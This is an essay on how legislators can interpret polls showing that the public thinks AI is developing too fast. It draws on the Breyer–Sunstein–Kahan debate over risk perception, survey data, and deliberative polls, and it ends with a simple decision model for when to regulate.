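A legislator can use a poll about AI's pace to learn how fast AI is developing or how fast her constituents would let it develop. For the first purpose, she has better sources in benchmark results and in the figures on training compute and unreleased models that a legislature can require companies to hand over. Once she has those, the poll adds almost nothing to her estimate of AI's pace.

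A policymaker who wants to know what pace of AI development her constituents would accept has to ask them or wait for them to vote, because no benchmark measures it and AI experts have no special authority on it. A poll is more specific than an election, since hardly anyone chooses a candidate because of AI.

But asking whether AI is moving too fast is a poor way to learn what pace people would accept. Suppose a constituent says "too fast" because she rates AI's pace at 8 out of 10 and would accept at most 6. If she has misjudged the pace, and would rate it at 5 after seeing the evidence, then AI is already moving at a pace she would accept, and she doesn't need a law to slow it.

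Legislators have to decide how far to follow opinions that may rest partly on mistakes. Lawyers and psychologists have debated the same question about pollution, nuclear power and guns for decades.

### Are public fears mistakes or values?

Stephen Breyer, later a U.S. Supreme Court justice, argued in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993) that public fears distort regulation. Zubler (1994), in a review with the same title, retells one of his examples. The clean-up of a toxic waste dump in New Hampshire cost an extra $9.3 million to make the soil safe for children to eat on 245 days a year instead of 70, even though the site was a swamp and no children ate soil there.

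Breyer blamed a vicious circle in which people misjudge a risk, Congress overreacts, and regulators working with uncertain science look arbitrary, which makes people more fearful. He wanted a small, prestigious group of civil servants, protected from political pressure, to set priorities across agencies. At Breyer's confirmation hearing, Senator Joe Biden called him "presumptuous and elitist".

The public can also worry too little. In 1990, advisers to the Environmental Protection Agency compared public and expert views of various risks. The public worried about industrial pollution of rivers and hardly at all about radon, an invisible radioactive gas that collects in houses. The experts ranked radon high and river pollution low. Progress inside AI laboratories can be similarly hard for the public to see. A legislature that followed public concern would probably react strongly to a break-in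 by AI agents, which makes the news, but might miss a year of rapid progress in unreleased models.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a similar case in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Kahan, Slovic and colleagues write in *Fear of Democracy* (2005) that he described many mental habits and social pressures that inflate people's estimates of risk. For example, someone who has just read about a plane crash may overestimate the danger of flying. Sunstein, too, wanted insulated experts to decide by weighing costs against benefits.

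Kahan and colleagues replied that Sunstein had left out culture. They argued that people's views about risk reflect their idea of a good society, so the fears he called irrational express values. Experts who set those fears aside may correct some errors, but they also separate the law from the kind of society citizens want.

Kahan's *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation* sets out three theories of how people judge risk. A nurse who thinks hospitals are adopting AI too fast could fit any of them. If she is a "rational weigher", she has compared the risks and benefits sensibly, and a legislator can trust her answer. If she is an "irrational weigher", she has reacted to a frightening story instead of making that comparison, and the legislator should ask an expert. If she is a "cultural evaluator", she is judging what it would mean for a society to leave the care of sick people to machines.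 An expert can tell her the machines' error rates but has no more authority than she does to decide what that would mean.

Sunstein (2006), in *Misfearing*, answered that cultural views of risk result from people's limited ability to reason about it. For instance, people pick up views from those around them, and a group can pass on a mistake as easily as a truth. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, replied that anyone genuinely committed to democracy can't simply dismiss popular views on those grounds. Kahan (2016) later called this dispute "an old but continuing debate".

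Both sides can be partly right about AI, because "too fast" combines a belief about how fast AI is moving with a judgment about how fast it should move. Sunstein's argument applies best to the belief. Someone who thinks that AI's abilities double every week is wrong, whatever her values. Kahan's argument applies best to the judgment. In a Quinnipiac University poll (2026), most people wanted a human to read their medical scans alongside an AI, even if the AI was more accurate. An analyst who counted only missed tumours might see no reason to pay for the human. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of adults had used a major AI tool, but fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on matters such as hiring, loans or parole without human supervision.

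Even these answers may not be purely about values. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, thought the result on scans reflected a lack of trust in AI. Some respondents may not have believed that the AI was more accurate. The pace people accept also depends on what they expect. The truck driver who told the Associated Press that he feared for his job might accept faster AI if he learned that his job was safe. Experts could help him estimate the risk, but they couldn't tell him how much of it he should bear so that other people can have cheaper freight.

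Zubler accepted Breyer's economics but thought regulators tend to underestimate ordinary people. He cited evidence that workers judge the risks of their own workplaces fairly accurately. That fits the earlier comparison of crime and prices, in which people were better at judging what they encountered every week. A legislator should probably give more weight to radiographers' views on AI in their own departments than to their views on AI in general.

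Kahan and colleagues also suggested that Sunstein's experts could be defended on the grounds that they keep the law out of divisive fights over whose vision of society should win. This defence will become more persuasive if people start to express party loyalty through their views about AI's pace, and the 22-point gap AP-NORC found between the parties is a hint that they might.

### Vox and Reason in 2023

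Two magazines took opposite sides in this dispute in the summer of 2023. In June, Reason's *Polls Reveal Americans' Fears About A.I.* noted that 61% of Americans thought AI could threaten civilisation and that almost 70% backed a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. It argued that these fears were largely unjustified, and that new machines have alarmed people for centuries, partly because the jobs machines will take are easier to picture than the ones they will create. It cited a Goldman Sachs prediction that AI would raise world output by 7%, and warned that blocking AI would block new jobs and growth.

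In August, Vox urged policymakers to heed the AI Policy Institute's finding that 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down. It argued that Washington's job is to protect the interests of voters rather than technology executives. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter that the poll seemed to show a split between elite and popular opinion.

Reason treated the public as weighing AI's benefits and risks irrationally, and many past fears of new machines do look exaggerated now. But the same Goldman Sachs report said AI could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation. A worker could believe both figures and still reasonably want AI to slow down, because other people might get most of the gains.

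Vox's argument also has a gap, because a legislator who knows that 72% want AI to slow down still doesn't know which law they want or what they would give up for it. Its argument about trust is stronger. Vox reported that 82% of voters didn't trust AI companies to regulate themselves, and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group, told Vox that people had learned this distrust from a decade of crises with technology. If she is right, their distrust is a judgement based on experience, which experts leave out when they calculate AI's risks on the assumption that companies will follow their own safety rules.

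Neither article gave a measurement of how fast AI was moving. A measurement wouldn't have settled the argument, which was about what a government owes to people who want a slower pace.

### Do people mean "faster than the rules"?

A legislator can learn more from questions about what people want the government to do. In AP-NORC's September 2026 poll, about 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times. About as many said the same about protecting workers, but only about half did about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with countries like China. A politician who argues that America must hurry to beat China is therefore appealing to one of the public's lower priorities, though Republicans care more about that competition than Democrats do.

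Many people also doubt that the government will regulate AI well. In January, Fox News found that 63% of voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 47% thought the government probably would not have a policy to ensure that people use AI appropriately, and another 20% thought it certainly would not. Yet 77% of voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

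So "too fast" may partly mean "faster than the government can regulate it". At least 22% of voters told Fox both that AI's use was moving too quickly and that they doubted the government's ability to regulate it, since 59% said one and 63% the other. Majorities of Republican men (55%) and supporters of Trump's MAGA movement (57%) were confident in the government, and Republicans were less likely than Democrats to say "too quickly". We would expect this pattern if confidence in regulation made people more tolerant of speed.

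But party loyalty could produce the same pattern, because Republicans have reasons both to trust a Republican administration and to share its enthusiasm for AI. Fox could separate the two explanations by checking whether, within each party, voters who trust the government to regulate AI are less likely to answer "too quickly".

If many people do mean "faster than the rules", a legislator could satisfy some of them by passing rules they trust, without slowing AI at all. A poll showing this would be very useful to her, because a slowdown could be expensive. She would still have to find a regulator people trust. About 4 in 10 adults told AP-NORC that they trusted neither party on AI, and only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to handle it. When Fox News asked voters in December 2025 who should oversee AI, 28% chose the technology industry,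 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president.

Voters under 30 were among the strongest supporters of a slower pace, but they also leaned towards letting the industry monitor itself. A member of Congress who took their caution as a request for a federal law could easily be wrong.

### What the answers leave out

People can tell a pollster they want caution without giving anything up. Most respondents to the Axios poll accepted delays to breakthroughs, but nobody told them which breakthroughs or how long the delay would be. Some might answer differently if the delay meant waiting two more years for a cancer drug.

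AP-NORC's list of priorities has a similar limit, because people rated each goal separately and could call them all important. If 80% rated human control highly and 50% rated innovation highly, at least 30% rated both highly. A legislator who has to trade one for the other can't tell from these figures which one those people would choose.

A sponsor can exploit this vagueness. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group, reported that just under two-thirds of adults supported immediately pausing the development of advanced AI until it is proven safe. The pause could last three months or for ever, depending on what counts as proof. A legislator who cited the result as a mandate for a particular bill would be adding details that respondents never saw.

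Pollsters could instead include a price in the question. For example, they could ask whether people would slow AI by a year if it cost the typical household $100, $500 or $2,000, with each amount shown to a different random third of the sample. If support was 70% at $100, 55% at $500 and 35% at $2,000, the legislator would know that majority support ends somewhere between $500 and $2,000. People find such sums hard to imagine, so she shouldn't take the exact amounts too seriously, but she would know whether people still support a slowdown when the cost is substantial.

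Some respondents may have no settled preference to report. The political scientist Philip Converse, in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), studied Americans who had answered the same political questions more than once, two years apart. On a typical issue, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side both times, when 10 in 20 would have done so by chance. Suppose that a share s of people have settled views and everyone else tosses a coin each time. Then

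s + (1 − s)/2 = 0.65,

which gives s = 0.3. In this simple model, seven people in ten have no settled view.

John Zaller argued in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) that people hold many conflicting thoughts about an issue and answer survey questions from whichever ones come to mind. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah who spoke to the Associated Press, regularly uses AI to create assignments but is deeply concerned about its effects on children. Someone with similarly mixed views could sincerely say that AI's pace is "about right" after a question about saving time at work, and "too fast" after one about children.

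AI is a newer subject than most of those Converse studied, so opinions about it could be even less stable. But a very large majority limits how many people can be guessing. Only 23% chose speed in the Axios poll. If everyone without a settled view had tossed a coin, half of them would have chosen speed, so they could have made up at most 46% of the sample. The limit would be higher if people without a settled view leaned towards the more agreeable answer, as they may well have done when the choice was between taking time and making mistakes.

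The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) interviewed most of the same people in spring and summer. If it asked them in two successive waves whether AI is moving too fast, it could count how many changed their answers. If few did, legislators could be more confident that the majority view reflects settled opinions.

### What happens when people have time to think?

Deliberative polls address both problems. The organisers survey a sample of the public, give them briefing materials with arguments on each side, let them talk in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. They also survey a control group that doesn't take part in the discussions. If the participants' views change more than the control group's, the event probably caused the difference.

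*Meta Community Forum* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes a weekend in October 2023 when 1,545 people in four countries met by video to discuss how chatbots should behave. Another 1,108 people served as controls. In every country, participants became more likely to think AI has a positive impact.

| Share who thought AI has a positive impact | United States | Germany | Spain | Brazil |
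|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discussions | 49.8% | 56.4% | 65.8% | 77.6% |
| After the discussions | 54.4% | 61.0% | 74.6% | 81.7% |
| Rise in points | 4.6 | 4.6 | 8.8 | 4.1 |

This is some evidence that people like AI more when they learn about it. But the American participants also became more aware of its faults. Their agreement that chatbots replicate biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points. An informed public might therefore think better of AI and still want it to slow down.

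The participants may have had more experience with AI than the general public, although Chang and colleagues call them highly representative. YouGov interviewed 4,082 Americans to recruit them, of whom a third were interested and 393 took part. About 60% of the American participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, while Pew found that year that 18% of U.S. adults had used ChatGPT. The wording and dates of the two surveys differ, but hardly enough to explain such a large gap.

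Meta, which makes AI chatbots, ran the event with Stanford University. The participants discussed whether chatbots should seem human, use people's past conversations or take part in romantic relationships. The topics didn't include how fast companies should develop more powerful chatbots. A company can shape the result by choosing the subject, just as a campaign group can.

Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 event in which 202 people from across the United States discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about people in areas such as housing and healthcare. The national control group had 273 members. These groups would be rather small for measuring views on AI's pace. If about 64% of each group said "too fast" at the end, the margin of error for the difference between them would be nearly 9 points. The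 organisers could detect smaller effects by comparing each person's answers before and after the discussion.

Citizens' assemblies give a smaller group more time than polls do. In EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland spent four days considering AI in November 2025. They concluded that AI is developing "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics". Their comparison with the speed of government supports the idea that "too fast" partly means "faster than the rules". They chose five issues for their proposals, including the role of the state, education and work, but none was about slowing AI down.

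The Swiss assembly can't show whether deliberation changed anyone's mind, because the only survey came before it. Of the 734 respondents, 70% already wanted public authorities to regulate AI's development strictly. The 40 participants came from the 177 respondents who were willing to give up two weekends, and who may be unusually interested in AI. A panel of 60 Belgians chosen by lot spent three months on AI in early 2024, according to Missions Publiques (2024), but they too were drafting a shared report, not measuring changes in opinion.

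No deliberative poll appears to have asked people both before and after they learned about AI whether it is moving too fast. Organisers could add the question at almost no cost. If the share saying "too fast" dropped sharply once people had seen measurements of AI's speed, a legislator could conclude that mistaken ideas about speed had inflated it. If the share stayed about the same, she would have good reason to treat it as a considered judgement about what pace is acceptable.

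### Four cases

Until then, a legislator has to act on ordinary polls. What she loses by following them depends on whether the public is alarmed and on how fast AI is really moving.

| | Measured pace is high | Measured pace is low |
|---|---|---|
| **Public is alarmed** | She acts in time but may restrict the wrong thing | She gives up benefits to slow something that is barely moving |
| **Public is calm** | She waits, and the rules come too late | She loses little now but is unprepared if AI speeds up |

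Policymakers are least likely to make a mistake by following the polls when the public is alarmed and AI is in fact moving fast. Even then, following them can do harm, because the public's alarm doesn't show what to restrict. Local bans on data centres are popular, but if companies build elsewhere, a town gives up jobs and tax revenue while the AI laboratories carry on.

If the public is alarmed while AI is moving slowly, a law to slow it could delay useful tools for little gain in safety. The extra millions spent in New Hampshire similarly achieved little, because they made soil safer for children at a site where there were none. If people object to what AI already does, a law might still be justified, but it should regulate those uses directly, since slowing new development would leave them in place.

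If the public is calm and AI is advancing slowly, inaction does little harm at first. But a legislature without any expertise in AI will need months to acquire it when the pace picks up. Paying a few specialists to track AI would guard against that delay at little expense.

Policymakers lose the most by giving the polls weight when AI is moving fast and the public hasn't noticed. Suppose a law takes 18 months from the first debate to enforcement, and the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months. If legislators start at once, AI will be completing tasks about 23 times as long when the law takes effect. If they wait a year for the public to become alarmed, the tasks will be about 180 times as long. With a doubling time of seven months, the figures are about 6 and 20. The rules might then cover systems that laboratories replaced long before.

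A legislator can compare these losses with a little algebra. Let M be the cost of having no rules if AI is moving fast, R the cost of having rules if it isn't, and p the probability that it is moving fast. She should want rules if pM is greater than (1 − p)R, or

p > R/(R + M).

If missing a fast period would do four times as much harm as an unnecessary rule, she should act whenever p is above 20%. In the illustrative numbers used earlier for a forecaster, a majority saying "too fast" raised the probability that AI had sped up from 50% to 53%, and the lack of such a majority lowered it to 25%. If she uses those numbers for p, she should act in either case. The poll would change her decision only if her threshold were between 25% and 53%, which would mean that missing a fast period did about 0.9 to 3 times as much harm as an unnecessary rule. This calculation leaves out what her constituents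 want, which is a separate reason to act, but it shows that a calm public isn't always a good enough reason to wait.

She may also face two of these cases at once. In 2026 the public was alarmed and AI's test scores were rising quickly, but the share of U.S. firms using AI was rising slowly. The 64% who said AI was moving too fast could give her a reason to adopt rules for laboratories quickly, but much less reason to hurry with rules for small businesses.

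Policymakers could use both polls and measurements by letting the public decide what level of risk is acceptable and using measurements to determine when the rules apply. For example, a legislature could consult a deliberative poll and then require outside safety tests for any model that can complete week-long tasks half the time. The rule would take effect when a model reached that threshold, even if nobody outside the laboratories had noticed the progress. But a company could avoid it by keeping its best results private, so the law would also have to give independent testers access to unreleased models and let them publish what they find.
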